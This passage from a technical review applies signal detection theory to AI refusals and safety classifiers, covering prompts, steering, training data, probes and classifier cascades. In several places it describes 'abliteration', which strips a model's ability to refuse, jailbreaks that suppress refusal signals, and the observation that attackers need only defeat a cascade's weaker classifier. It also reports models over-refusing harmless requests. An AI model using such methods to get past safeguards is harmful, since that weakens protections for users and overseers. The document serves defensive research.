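| Clarity | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.188 |

Prompts that stressed refusal gave the lowest average criterion, 0.302, and prompts that stressed answering gave the highest, 0.553. All 13 models had a lower criterion with the refusal prompts than with the answering prompts. For a model with a d' of 2.37, about the average here, switching from the answering prompts to the refusal prompts would raise detection from 74% to 81% and false alarms from 4% to 7%.

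More surprisingly, clearer instructions hardly changed how well the models discriminated, but made them refuse more of both the requests they should refuse and those they should answer. As the prompts went from vague to explicit to explicit with a fallback, the average c fell from 0.506 to 0.435 to 0.363, while d' was 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41.

Prompt families had a small effect on d', which averaged 2.46 for prompts that stressed answering and 2.25 for those that stressed evidence. The average d' of individual models varied much more, from 0.98 for a DeepSeek model to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A developer who needs much better discrimination in refusals would gain far more by changing the model than by rewriting its instructions.

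The top of that ranking of models is uncertain because the commercial models received only 28 to 30 requests each. Only eight of the 28 requests that all 13 models received were unsafe, so one request changes a model's detection rate by 12.5 percentage points. The comparison between prompts is more reliable. Prompt family had a larger effect on c (0.215) than on d' (0.060) on those 28 requests alone, and the same was true for the ten open-weight models on the full set (0.360 and 0.063).

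The scoring also counts any reply other than a refusal as letting the request through. If a model responds to a suspicious request by asking what the user needs it for, the analysis records a miss, even though the question is sensible and the model has done no harm yet. Such questions made up about a third of all replies, and nearly half under the prompts that encouraged them. This may partly explain why those prompts had a d' of only 2.28.

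A small language model labelled the replies without seeing the requests. A person checked 105 of the labels and agreed with 72. Most of the disagreements were about replies that offered a safe alternative.

Gupta and Tanwisuth calculated each model's ROC curve from its average d' over the prompts, assuming equal variance, rather than measuring the curve directly. If a model's true curve has a slope other than 1 when plotted in z-values, some of the small effects on d' could have come from shifts in the criterion alone.

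### Steering and distillation move the criterion, and correct labels move both

Researchers with access to a model's weights can intervene more deeply than a system prompt does. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a different decision, whether to use a tool. Most of the paper's questions describe a physical situation. For example, a humidifier helps a very dry room and harms a dangerously wet one, while an industrial dehumidifier does the opposite. The model must consider the state of the room as well as what each machine does.

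A fixed rule scores each action by how many steps closer it brings the situation to normal. If a very dry room is two steps from normal, a humidifier that adds two steps of moisture scores +2. A dehumidifier that removes three steps scores −3. The right answer is "yes" whenever the score, ΔU, is above zero. The researchers then fitted each model's answers with the curve

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ΔU − τ))).

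The slope a measures sensitivity, the counterpart of d'. The criterion τ is the score at which the fitted curve reaches 50%, so a model with a positive τ outputs "yes" too rarely. The researchers tested 44 open models. Of the 21 with reasoning mode off and a well-determined criterion, 18 acted too rarely.

The first intervention was activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations as it runs. Dong and colleagues found this list by training a probe to predict the model's own yes-or-no answers, without using the correct answers. They tested it on When2Call, a benchmark in which a model must decide whether to call a piece of software. Steering raised Mistral-Small-24B's call rate from 37% to 55% and lowered its criterion, c, from +0.39 to −0.13. Accuracy fell by about three points.

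This experiment alone can't show that steering leaves discrimination unchanged, because the researchers chose only among steering strengths that kept d' within 25% of its original value. Of 16 models, 11 became significantly readier to act, but only four of those 11 passed all the further checks, including a comparison with random directions.

The second intervention made the change permanent. The researchers trained each of four models to reproduce the answer probabilities of its own steered copy, a process called distillation. As a contrast, they trained the same models on the correct answers. The table shows the results on questions held out from training:

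| Model | a before | a after distillation | a after training on answers | τ before | τ after distillation | τ after training on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.09 | +2.33 | −2.11 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.22 | +1.88 | +0.86 | +0.18 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.56 | +2.17 | +0.30 | −0.41 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.16 | +3.47 | +0.19 | +0.08 |

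Distillation moved τ a long way without significantly changing a. A nonsignificant change can still be real, and Mistral's drop of 0.17 might be, since its estimated error is 0.10. Five other benchmarks provide better evidence because the researchers could calculate the AUC, which doesn't depend on the criterion. After distillation, the AUC stayed within about 0.01 of its earlier value for every model, even though the models were more likely to act on all five benchmarks.

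A rise in d' can be misleading when c also changes. On QuestBench, one of these benchmarks, Qwen3-8B's d' rose by 0.72 and its c fell by 1.99, but its AUC fell slightly. The ROC curve had a slope of 1.42 in z-values, so whenever z(F) rises by 1, z(H) rises by 1.42, d' rises by 0.42 and c falls by 1.21. A fall of 1.99 in c should therefore raise d' by about 0.69 with no change in the underlying scores, close to the observed 0.72. Anyone who reports that a new prompt or training method has improved d' should check whether the change in c explains the rise, or compare detection at equal false-alarm rates.

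Training on correct answers, by contrast, raised sensitivity (d') by about 0.5 to 1.2 and accuracy on the held-out questions by 17 to 24 points. It also moved the criterion close to zero. Accuracy fell when the researchers shuffled the answers among similar questions, so the gain came from the correct answers rather than the additional training. But the gain was confined to this kind of question. On the other benchmarks, sensitivity rose for some models and fell for others, and training on shuffled answers produced changes just as large.

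Letting a model reason before it answers significantly raised sensitivity in four models with 4 billion parameters or fewer and in none of the larger ones. In three of the larger models, including Qwen3.5-27B, it instead shifted the criterion toward acting.

Some of the apparent reluctance was only a preference for the word "no". When Dong and colleagues asked whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant "use it", three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B still mostly answered "no". The other 12 models they tested remained reluctant even after allowing for this preference. Hu found something similar in safety judgments by swapping the answer letters, so a model's criterion for harm may partly be a preference for a particular letter or word. Asking the question both ways is an easy way to check for this.

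The same arithmetic applies to harm detection, as does the warning that a push in a fixed direction helps only models whose criterion is too far in the opposite direction. Steering five models towards action lowered balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the correct-rejection rate) in 12 of 25 combinations of model and benchmark. When the researchers used 50 labelled examples to choose the direction and strength, only one combination got worse. Adding a constant to the model's score for one answer word worked about as well, as one would expect if steering mostly moves a threshold.

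The sizes of the effects probably don't carry over to safety classifiers, because people disguise harmful requests but have no reason to disguise a wet room as a dry one. Balanced accuracy is also a poor guide to performance at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. Training on one set of tool questions didn't reliably improve decisions about other tools, so a safety team should test any gain in discrimination on kinds of harm that were not in the training data.

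### Training on reasons instead of apologies

When developers train a model to refuse, the example replies usually begin with an apology such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then give a reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested whether the apology does harm. They trained four base models, which had no earlier safety training, on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. In one version, the replies to the harmful requests contained the apology and the reason. In the other, they contained only the reason. A model trained on reasons alone might respond to a question about blowing up a house by explaining that this is illegal and dangerous, without saying that it refuses.

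The tests used two sets of openly harmful requests and two sets of harmless ones with alarming wording, such as how to blow up a balloon. The values below are calculated from the published compliance rates, pooled over about 620 harmful and 550 harmless requests. Each cell shows the result with the apology, then without it.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d' | c |
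|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% → 97% | 60% → 35% | 1.80 → 2.32 | −1.15 → −0.78 |
| Mistral-7B | 99% → 96% | 48% → 24% | 2.44 → 2.42 | −1.17 → −0.50 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99% → over 99% | 52% → 32% | 2.17 → about 3.0 | −1.14 → about −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98% → 97% | 53% → 29% | 1.98 → 2.43 | −1.06 → −0.66 |

On these figures, Gemma's gain was nearly all in discrimination, Mistral only became less ready to refuse, and Llama and Qwen did both. But the estimates are fragile because the models refused almost every harmful request. Mistral's published rates with the apology fit anything from three to seven misses in 620 harmful requests, and d' would be 2.6 with three misses but 2.3 with seven.

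Kim and Kim also ran the models on four benchmarks of harder requests, including jailbreaks. These provide a better test because detection is well below 100%. With the apology, Llama refused about 79% of these requests on average. If dropping the apology had only moved the criterion far enough to cut false refusals from 60% to 35%, the equal-variance model predicts that Llama would have refused about 57%. It refused 80%. Mistral refused 84% with the apology and 85% without it, compared with a prediction of 63%. Averaging over four benchmarks makes these predictions rough, but the gaps are more than 20 points. Discrimination very probably improved in Mistral too, even though the easier requests didn't show it.

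The judge scored replies to harmless and harmful requests by different standards. For harmless requests, it counted a reply as a refusal if it was evasive or preoccupied with risks. For harmful ones, a vague alternative could count as compliance. Under the standard for harmful requests, Llama trained on reasons alone would count as having answered about 78% of the harmless requests instead of 65%, and its d' would be about 2.7. Kim and Kim don't report the same comparison for Llama trained with the apology, so part of the improvement might come from less hedging in the replies.

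Two further experiments suggest why a fixed apology hurts. In the first, the researchers began each reason with "Thank you for asking!", which contains no hint of refusal. Llama's refusals of harmless requests rose from 35% to 55%, so a repeated opening can increase refusals even when it isn't an apology. In the second, they added the apology only to training replies to requests containing a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", Llama answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, down from 88%. When it was "money", the rate fell from 60% to 36%. Harmless questions without the chosen word were mostly unaffected.

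The apology seems to raise the scores of harmless requests that share a word with harmful ones. Across all requests, this looks like lower d', and moving the threshold can't undo it without also letting through harmful requests.

The content of the reasons also mattered, mostly by shifting the criterion. Some training replies named the requested act ("counterfeiting money is illegal"), and others referred only to "this kind of behavior". Naming the act raised the implied d' by only 0.1 to 0.2 in the four models and raised c by 0.2 to 0.4. Kim and Kim interpret the fall in false refusals as better ability to distinguish harmful from harmless requests. Judging by the rates, most of the fall was probably due to a greater willingness to answer, and harmful compliance rose slightly in all four models.

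### Does refusal understate what a model recognises?

A model might internally represent a request as harmful and still answer it, or represent it as harmless and still refuse. The d' of its refusals would then be lower than the d' of its internal evidence. Gupta and Tanwisuth acknowledge that their analysis doesn't directly measure the ability to recognise harmful requests.

Several experiments show that a model's refusals can change without a change in which instructions it represents as harmful. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), adding one direction to a model's activations could make it refuse harmless instructions. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, identified a second direction, for harmfulness. Steering along this direction could lead models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while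 steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing whether the model represented the instruction as harmful. They also report that a model may internally represent an instruction as harmless and still refuse it.

The clearest case of a change that leaves discrimination nearly intact is "abliteration", which removes the refusal direction from an open model so that it can no longer refuse. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, trained simple probes on the activations of 12 small models, including four abliterated ones. The probes had a mean AUC of 0.982 and caught 79.7% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. The AUC for each abliterated model was within 0.003 of the AUC for the version that still refused. Harmful and harmless requests can therefore be distinguished from an abliterated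 model's activations about as well as before, even though its refusals no longer show the difference.

Reblitz-Richardson's *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about moral judgment. Removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, cut its refusal rate from 25% to zero but barely changed its score on moral judgments (0.73 and 0.75). By swapping parts of the activations between matched requests, Reblitz-Richardson found that refusal in this model depends on a narrow signal of harm and makes little use of the model's broader moral information. Llama's refusals, by contrast, drew on broad moral content, while GPT-OSS could refuse or comply depending on its own written reasoning.

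This gap is easy to overstate. A probe is a new classifier trained on labelled examples, so its success shows that the activations contain information about harm, not that the model uses it. A large angle between two directions also doesn't prove that they represent different things. Llorente-Saguer found an angle of about 73° between the harm and refusal directions, but each direction separated harmful from harmless prompts well when applied to the activations used to find the other, with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99. The two directions came from different ways of summarising the activations, which alone could account for much of the angle.

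The internal signal can also be weak. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that, in a multilingual model, the gap between the harmful and harmless averages along the harm direction peaked at 0.95 standard deviations, in a middle layer. This gap is measured like d', and many models' refusals have a higher d'. The changes that accompany refusal were much larger, came in later layers and were nearly at right angles to the harm direction. Some high probe scores also reflect easy comparisons, as Schwarz showed with matched pairs.

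Still, a model's activations seem to contain more information about whether a prompt is harmful than its refusals reflect. In Mishra and colleagues' comparison at equal false-alarm rates, activation monitors caught more harmful prompts than refusals did, though the monitors missed over half.

If the activations separate harmful from harmless requests better than the refusals do, a developer can run a probe alongside the model, or train the model so that its refusals follow the internal signal more closely. *HARC* (2026) takes the second approach, with a fine-tuning method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together so that jailbreaks can't suppress them as easily. The abstract reports better safety without a loss of general ability.

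Training on reasons alone may work partly in this way, since 256 examples are unlikely to teach a model much about harm that it hadn't learned in pretraining. Either approach could raise the d' of refusals without improving the model's recognition of harm, but neither would help with requests whose harm isn't reflected in the activations.

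## How can the two score distributions be pulled apart?

Developers can try to improve separation by changing the training data, giving the classifier more context, changing how training penalises errors, or combining several scores. All of these take more work than moving a threshold, which is a good reason to be strict about what counts as success.

### What counts as better separation

A change has improved separation if the detection rate rises at a fixed false-alarm rate on the same test items. Fixing the false-alarm rate ensures that the gain doesn't come just from flagging more items. The fixed rate should be one the company would use, because a classifier can gain AUC while detecting less at a 0.1% false-alarm rate.

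Testing both classifiers on the same items ensures that a gain isn't due to an easier second test, and it makes small gains easier to detect. Suppose an old classifier catches 140 of 200 harmful items and a new one catches 155 at the same false-alarm rate. If they were tested on different items, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time. If they were tested on the same 200 items, the comparison depends only on the items that one caught and the other missed. With 30 items caught only by the new classifier and 15 only by the old one, the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance falls to about 4%.

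Detection measured at a single low false-alarm rate is noisy because it depends on a few high-scoring benign items. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues dealt with this by averaging detection over false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale.

### Distance between the averages

Two recent papers use a weaker test, the distance between the average harmful item and the average benign one, which is only the numerator of d'. Multiplying every score by 1,000 also multiplies this distance by 1,000 but leaves the ROC curve unchanged. Averages 1 unit apart with a standard deviation of 0.25 give a d' of 4, while averages 10 units apart with a standard deviation of 10 give a d' of only 1.

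Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, built a fast prompt classifier on embeddings, lists of 384 numbers that represent a text's meaning. Their condition for reliable classification is that the average harmful and average benign embeddings are more than some minimum distance apart. They don't mention how widely the embeddings spread around those averages. They cite the classifier's good results as confirmation. Its AUC of 0.990 shows that the scores separate harmful from benign test items, but AUC depends on spread as well as distance, so this result doesn't support using distance alone.

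The harmful and benign test prompts were also easy to tell apart for reasons unrelated to harm. All the benign prompts came from one English collection. The harmful ones came from other collections, and 800 of the 2,568 were in Bengali. A rule that flagged anything in Bengali would catch 31% of the harmful prompts with practically no false alarms.

Some of the reported scores also contradict each other. At a threshold of 0.25, the best classifier's precision and recall imply about 124 false alarms among 2,000 benign prompts, but the paper gives the highest benign score as 0.027. Based on that maximum, it recommends lowering the threshold to 0.03 for one family of disguised prompts, which it says would add no false alarms. If 124 benign prompts score above 0.25, though, at least that many also score above 0.03.

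The second paper compares distances across language models, which is riskier still. In *DeepSight*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the distance between the average safe and average harmful activations inside each model. It was 2,998.57 for Gemma-3-27B and 1.89 for Mistral-Small-24B. They attribute Gemma's poor results on fine distinctions to too much separation, and Mistral's poor results under attack to too little.

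Neither conclusion follows, because the two models' activations may be on different scales. Borderline items in Gemma lay 3,893 from the safe average, even further than the harmful average did, as one would expect if all distances in that model were large. Mistral's d' would be 4.7 if its standard deviation along the line between the averages were 0.4, while Gemma's would be 1 if its standard deviation were 3,000. Zhang and colleagues are right that a new threshold can't fix heavily overlapping distributions, but a distance of 1.89 between Mistral's averages doesn't show that its distributions overlap. Training a probe on each model's activations and measuring its ROC curve would show how much each model's distributions overlap.

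### Boundary examples

A classifier learns whatever separates its training examples. If every training text that mentions malware is harmful, the classifier can get the right answer from that word alone, and it will later flag security researchers. The usual remedy is to add boundary examples, which are benign items that resemble harmful ones in everything except intent.

*HaloGuard 1.0* did this on a large scale. It divided harmful requests into narrow subcategories and used language models to write a benign twin for each, with the same topic and much of the same vocabulary but a legitimate purpose, such as history, journalism or law enforcement. The source pool contained 155,769 of these twins. Benign items close to some kind of harm made up 48% of the 1.26 million final records, more than the harmful items. Each twin went into the same data split as its harmful partner. Otherwise the classifier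 could have trained on one and been tested on the other, and recognising the topic might have been mistaken for understanding the intent.

The smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 90.9 on seven benchmarks, compared with 87.0 for the best rival, a model about nine times its size. It flagged 4.3% of benign prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones, for a d' of about 3.0. These results don't show how much the twins contributed, because the developers don't report training the same model without them. The comparison also gives only F1 for the rivals, so the false-alarm rates may differ.

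The results for the larger model, with 4 billion parameters, show why the false-alarm rate has to be held fixed. The model has 4.7% false alarms and 7.7% misses in one table, and 3.5% and 9.6% in another. Both pairs imply a d' of about 3.1, so they could be two thresholds on one curve. Either way, the larger model is barely better than the smaller one at telling harmful content from benign.

The twins also worked less well in some languages, although the developers translated them along with the harmful prompts. On a separate multilingual benchmark, the smaller model flagged 68.5% of benign prompts in Indic languages and missed 5.8% of harmful ones, which gives a d' of only 1.1. The developers attributed this to having less training data in those languages.

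Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, ran the controlled comparison that HaloGuard lacks. They trained probes to detect when an AI agent has just read text containing a planted instruction. The agents worked in four simulated applications for banking, office work, Slack and travel booking.

In the standard training data, the benign examples are other moments in the same attacked conversations. Harmful and benign examples therefore differ in when they occur and how much text the agent has just read. A simple classifier given only seven numbers about position and length, and no model activations, reached an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 on the standard test.

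Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of boundary example. A clean twin is the same moment of the same task without the planted instruction. A look-alike has the planted text's formatting but contains a harmless notice. They also added ordinary moments from clean conversations and some attacks without the formatting. The table gives medians over six language models, with the same type of classifier and the same test items in each comparison:

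| | Familiar applications: standard data | With boundary examples | New applications: standard data | With boundary examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, attacks against clean twins | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Clean twins flagged | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| Look-alikes flagged | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
| Unformatted attacks flagged | 97% | 96% | 89% | 58% |
| Successful attacks caught | 91% | 95% | 69% | 82% |

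The last row covers attacks that had fooled the agent and uses a threshold that flags 1% of normal traffic in the training applications. The other percentages use the default threshold of 0.5.

In familiar applications, the new data clearly improved separation. False alarms on clean twins fell by 42 percentage points, and the probes caught almost as many unformatted attacks as before. In new applications, false alarms also fell sharply, but mostly because the criterion rose. The rates for clean twins and unformatted attacks give an increase in d' from only about 1.5 to 1.8, while c went from −0.5 to +0.7. The AUC also barely changed.

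Each kind of example mainly removed the shortcut it was designed for. In familiar applications, adding only the twins cut the false-alarm rate on twins from 57% to 22%, but on look-alikes only from 96% to 89%. Adding only the look-alikes cut the rate on look-alikes to 12% and on twins to 37%. Adding both cut these rates to 9% and 16%. A developer therefore has to know which shortcuts a classifier is using before writing examples to block them. The test also allowed another shortcut, because each application reused a single attacker account and a probe could learn to recognise the account's name.

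The same idea works for images. *SafetyPairs* (2025) edited unsafe images just enough to make them safe and added the results to the training data of small image classifiers. The classifiers did better on held-out images and needed fewer training examples.

### Reading the answer together with the request

More context, such as the request that led to an answer, can't reduce the best achievable separation. Any rule that uses only the answer can also be applied when the request is available, so the best rule for the pair must catch at least as many harmful cases at every false-alarm rate. A trained classifier may fall short of that best rule, so any gain has to be measured.

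Cunningham and colleagues compared their exchange classifier with the older design, which reads the request and the answer separately. They set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations and paid people to break them. They counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. The testers found 13 such methods in 695,000 attempts on the older design and 2 in 226,000 on the exchange classifier, about half the rate. In live use, the share of traffic refused also fell by about half, from 0.073% to 0.038%.

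Better separation should reduce both vulnerabilities and refusals, but the evidence that vulnerabilities fell is weak. If the two systems were equally robust, there would still be about a 25% chance of finding two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier also used a larger model to check answers, which made the system 50% more expensive, so context may not explain all of the improvement.

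### Penalising isolated confident errors

A probe that monitors an answer as the model writes it produces a score after every token (a word or part of one). A single score above the threshold stops the answer, so the probe has 1,000 chances to raise a false alarm on a harmless answer of 1,000 tokens. If each score had a 0.01% chance of causing a false alarm, independently of the others, the probe would stop 9.5% of harmless answers of that length.

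The first remedy in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is to average the raw score, z, over 16 neighbouring tokens. A freak token that adds 32 to its own score then adds only 2 to the average. The second is a change to the loss, the number that training tries to make small. Normally, the loss for an answer is the average of the losses at each token, −ln(probability given to the correct label). Cunningham and colleagues instead give the token at position t the weight

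w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s),

where the sum runs over all positions s in the answer. The loss therefore depends mostly on the places where the probe is most confident of harm.

Suppose, without the smoothing, that a harmless answer has 99 tokens with z = −4 (a 2% probability of harm) and one with z = 3 (95%). The ordinary average loss is 0.05, so the error would barely affect training. The new weights give the misclassified token 92% of the weight, which raises the loss to 2.8.

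Harmful answers often begin innocently. The label covers the whole answer, so an ordinary loss penalises the probe for giving the innocent opening a low score. The weights also remove most of this penalty. If the tokens in the opening half have z = −4 and the rest have z = 3, the ordinary loss is 2.0, but the weighted loss is 0.05 because the opening has almost no weight.

To test this, the researchers trained probes with neither change, with each alone and with both. They set every probe's threshold to give a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, then tested the probes on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to extract dangerous information. Each change reduced the number of harmful answers that got through, and using both reduced it most. This comparison meets the standard of proof because the false-alarm limit and the test items were the same throughout. Reading activations from every layer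 of the model also helped, and about 1.4% of attacks then succeeded.

However, a 0.1% limit on general conversations can still leave some groups of users with many false alarms. The probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the separate classifier did.

### Combining two scores

Suppose two classifiers are equally good. Each gives benign items a mean of 0 and harmful items a mean of d', with a standard deviation of 1. Within each class, the two scores have a correlation of ρ. Adding them gives a new score whose means are 2d' apart. Its variance is 1 + 1 + 2ρ, so its standard deviation is √(2(1 + ρ)), and

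combined d' = 2d' / √(2(1 + ρ)) = d' × √(2/(1 + ρ)).

The second classifier adds nothing if it makes the same errors as the first (ρ = 1). If their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the errors partly cancel and d' rises by a factor of √2.

The same argument works for n scores. If they are independent, the means of the sum are nd' apart and its standard deviation is √n, so d' rises by a factor of √n. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the sum is n + n(n − 1)ρ, and

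combined d' = d' × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

As n grows, this approaches d'/√ρ, however many classifiers the developer adds. For classifiers with a d' of 2, which detect 14% of harmful items at 0.1% false alarms when used alone, the formulas give:

| Correlation | d' with two | Detection at 0.1% false alarms | d' with four | Detection at 0.1% false alarms | Highest possible d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
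| 0.9 | 2.05 | 15% | 2.08 | 16% | 2.11 |
| 0.3 | 2.48 | 27% | 2.90 | 43% | 3.65 |
| 0 | 2.83 | 40% | 4.00 | 82% | no limit |

Combining real classifiers produces a smaller gain than the bottom row shows because they read the same text and often learn from the same training data, so they misjudge the same unusual items. Adding a second classifier that evaluates the item differently can help more than using three copies of the first.

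The correlation between two scores has to be measured separately within the harmful items and within the benign items. Two good scores will correlate across a mixture of both because both are higher for harmful items. If each score has a d' of 2 and half the items are harmful, a within-class correlation of 0.3 becomes 0.65 overall.

If the two scores aren't equally good, adding them with equal weights can give a lower d' than using the stronger score alone. For d' values of 2 and 1 and a correlation of 0.3, the simple sum has a d' of 1.86. The best weights are proportional to 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.7 for the stronger score and 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4 for the weaker one, and give a d' of 2.04. At a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the weaker score is zero.

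Averaging a probe's scores over neighbouring tokens also combines observations, but too long a window dilutes the signal. Suppose a harmful passage has k tokens, each scoring δ standard deviations higher than normal, with independent noise. Averaging over a window of M tokens that contains the whole passage raises the mean by kδ/M and leaves a standard deviation of 1/√M, so d' is kδ/√M. A 16-token passage has a d' of 4δ in a window of 16, but only 0.4δ in a window of 1,600. In practice, windows of around 16 tokens worked best for Cunningham and colleagues. In the earlier study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, a probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested.

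### A probe and a separate classifier

Probes are useful to combine with other classifiers because they add very little computation. For Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

Classifiers that reuse the main model's computation need little extra compute, and they don't perform much worse as a result. In the earlier study, the best probes did about as well as a separate classifier that used 2% as much compute as the main model. Retraining only the main model's last layer did about as well as a separate classifier that used 25%. Both methods benefit from information about the text that a much larger model has already computed.

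The main experiment in *Constitutional Classifiers++* tested a probe trained on Claude Sonnet 4's activations and two separate classifiers, alone and in combination. The smaller classifier was about a third the size of the larger. The refusal limit and the roughly 7,000 attempts were the same as before. Alone, the probe let fewer attacks through than the smaller classifier and nearly matched the larger one. The probe and the larger classifier together did much better than either alone. Combining the two separate classifiers helped only a little, even though it took more compute.

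The formula predicts this pattern if the probe's scores are less correlated with the larger classifier's than the smaller classifier's are, and on the attack attempts they were. The researchers don't report the correlations for benign items, which affect how far the threshold can fall without causing more false alarms. They also chose each pair's weights on the test set, which would normally inflate the result, but equal weights did nearly as well for the best pair. A more serious limitation is that the attempts were collected earlier, so none were designed to fool this particular combination.

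### What a cascade does to the two thresholds

In a cascade, a low-compute classifier selects which items a better classifier examines. The system refuses an item only if it passes both classifiers' thresholds. The first threshold determines which items get the second examination, and the second determines which of those the system refuses.

When a second classifier examines whatever the first one flags, the first threshold should be low. A false alarm at the first stage adds to the second classifier's workload but doesn't directly interrupt anyone, while a harmful item missed there never reaches the second classifier. Under the equal-variance model, a first classifier with a d' of 3 catches 46% of harmful items at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and 92% at a rate of 5.5%.

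The second threshold then controls the refusals, and it can be lower than if the second classifier worked alone. Suppose the second classifier has a d' of 4. Alone, it would catch 82% of harmful items at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Behind the first classifier, it receives only 5.5% of benign items, so it can flag 1.8% of those and keep the overall false-alarm rate at 0.1%. If the two classifiers' errors were independent, the second would catch 97% of the harmful items that reach it, and the cascade would catch 0.92 × 0.97, or 89%, of all harmful items.

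A cascade can therefore outperform the stronger of its two classifiers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues observed a slight gain and attributed it to uncorrelated errors. With a low first threshold, the weaker classifier cleared many benign items that the stronger one would have flagged, but it cleared few harmful ones. They warn that the gain may disappear against real attackers, who need only find something that reliably gets past the weaker classifier.

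The final system of Cunningham and colleagues combines both ideas. A probe scores every exchange, and a separate classifier also scores those the probe rates high enough. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In a month of silent testing on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the full system would have refused roughly one in 110 of those.

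| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The drop in refusal rate from the 0.38% reported in 2025 to 0.05% overstates the improvement. When the researchers rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, so a fairer estimate of the reduction is about a third. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two before it. Its clearest advantage is that it uses less than one-fortieth of the compute the exchange classifier needs.

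The final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but testers found only one, which is too few to estimate the true rate well. The evidence is stronger that the three newer systems, which all read the answer together with the request, are as a group more robust than the older design. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts on the newer systems, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older one. If all four systems were equally robust, the older design would have had at least 13 of the 21 vulnerabilities only about 4% of the time. This comparison is still rough, because the researchers changed the rewards and half of the questions during testing. Experts outside the reward programme also broke the cascade that had no probe, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

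### Reasoning before classifying

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning's Razor* that letting a model reason before it decides can reduce the separation between harmful and benign scores at strict thresholds. They trained Llama-3-8B to detect harmful prompts and replies, then tested it on nine sets of examples with and without written reasoning. They scored each example by the probability the model gave to the word "unsafe" as its verdict.

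Reasoning raised average accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6% but lowered detection at a 1% false-alarm rate from 40.0% to 13.8%. Someone choosing by accuracy alone would pick the version that catches about a third as much harm at that rate.

To see how this happens, the researchers stopped the reasoning after each token and asked the model for a verdict. The model initially gave one harmless request, for a short video script about making money with AI tools, a 9% probability of being unsafe. As it wrote about scams and vulnerable viewers, that probability rose to 99%. The probability also rose, on average, across the harmless items that the model ended up flagging.

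More extreme probabilities alone wouldn't change the ROC curve, so reasoning must also have moved some benign items above many harmful ones. The reported rates fit this explanation. With reasoning, detection was 13.8% at 1% false alarms, 46.0% at 5% and 76.9% at 15.3%. Plotted as z-values, these points have a slope of about 1.4, which suggests that benign scores were more spread out than harmful ones. When few false alarms are allowed, a few very high benign scores are enough to push the threshold above most harmful scores.

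Asking a model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 worked even worse than using the probability of its verdict. For the reasoning model QwQ-32B, average detection at 1% false alarms was 15.5% using stated confidence with reasoning, compared with 30.6% using verdict probabilities without reasoning. Models tend to give the same few round numbers, so many items get the same score. If 3% of benign items share the top score, the only way to stay under 1% false alarms is to flag nothing.

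Asking for more certainty can recover some of the loss. Telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its detection rate with reasoning on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1%, at a 1% false alarm rate. Separation improved at that limit, since shifting the criterion alone would have left the detection rate unchanged. Even so, the model generally did better without reasoning.

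Reasoning sometimes improves detection. The researchers also tested whether models could detect answers that their source documents didn't support. On questions about Covid research, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's detection at 1% false alarms from 26.6% to 70.6%. Over all six sets of questions, reasoning lowered detection from 51.8% to 39.2%, but averaging the scores with and without reasoning raised it to 58.0%. The two modes evidently made different mistakes, which the formula for combined scores requires for averaging to help. The researchers didn't report the same test for harmful text, and they used models from 2024 and 2025. A developer with a newer model would therefore need to measure both modes, and their average, at the false-alarm rate it intends to use.

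## What did Anthropic's changes to Claude Fable 5's safeguards improve?

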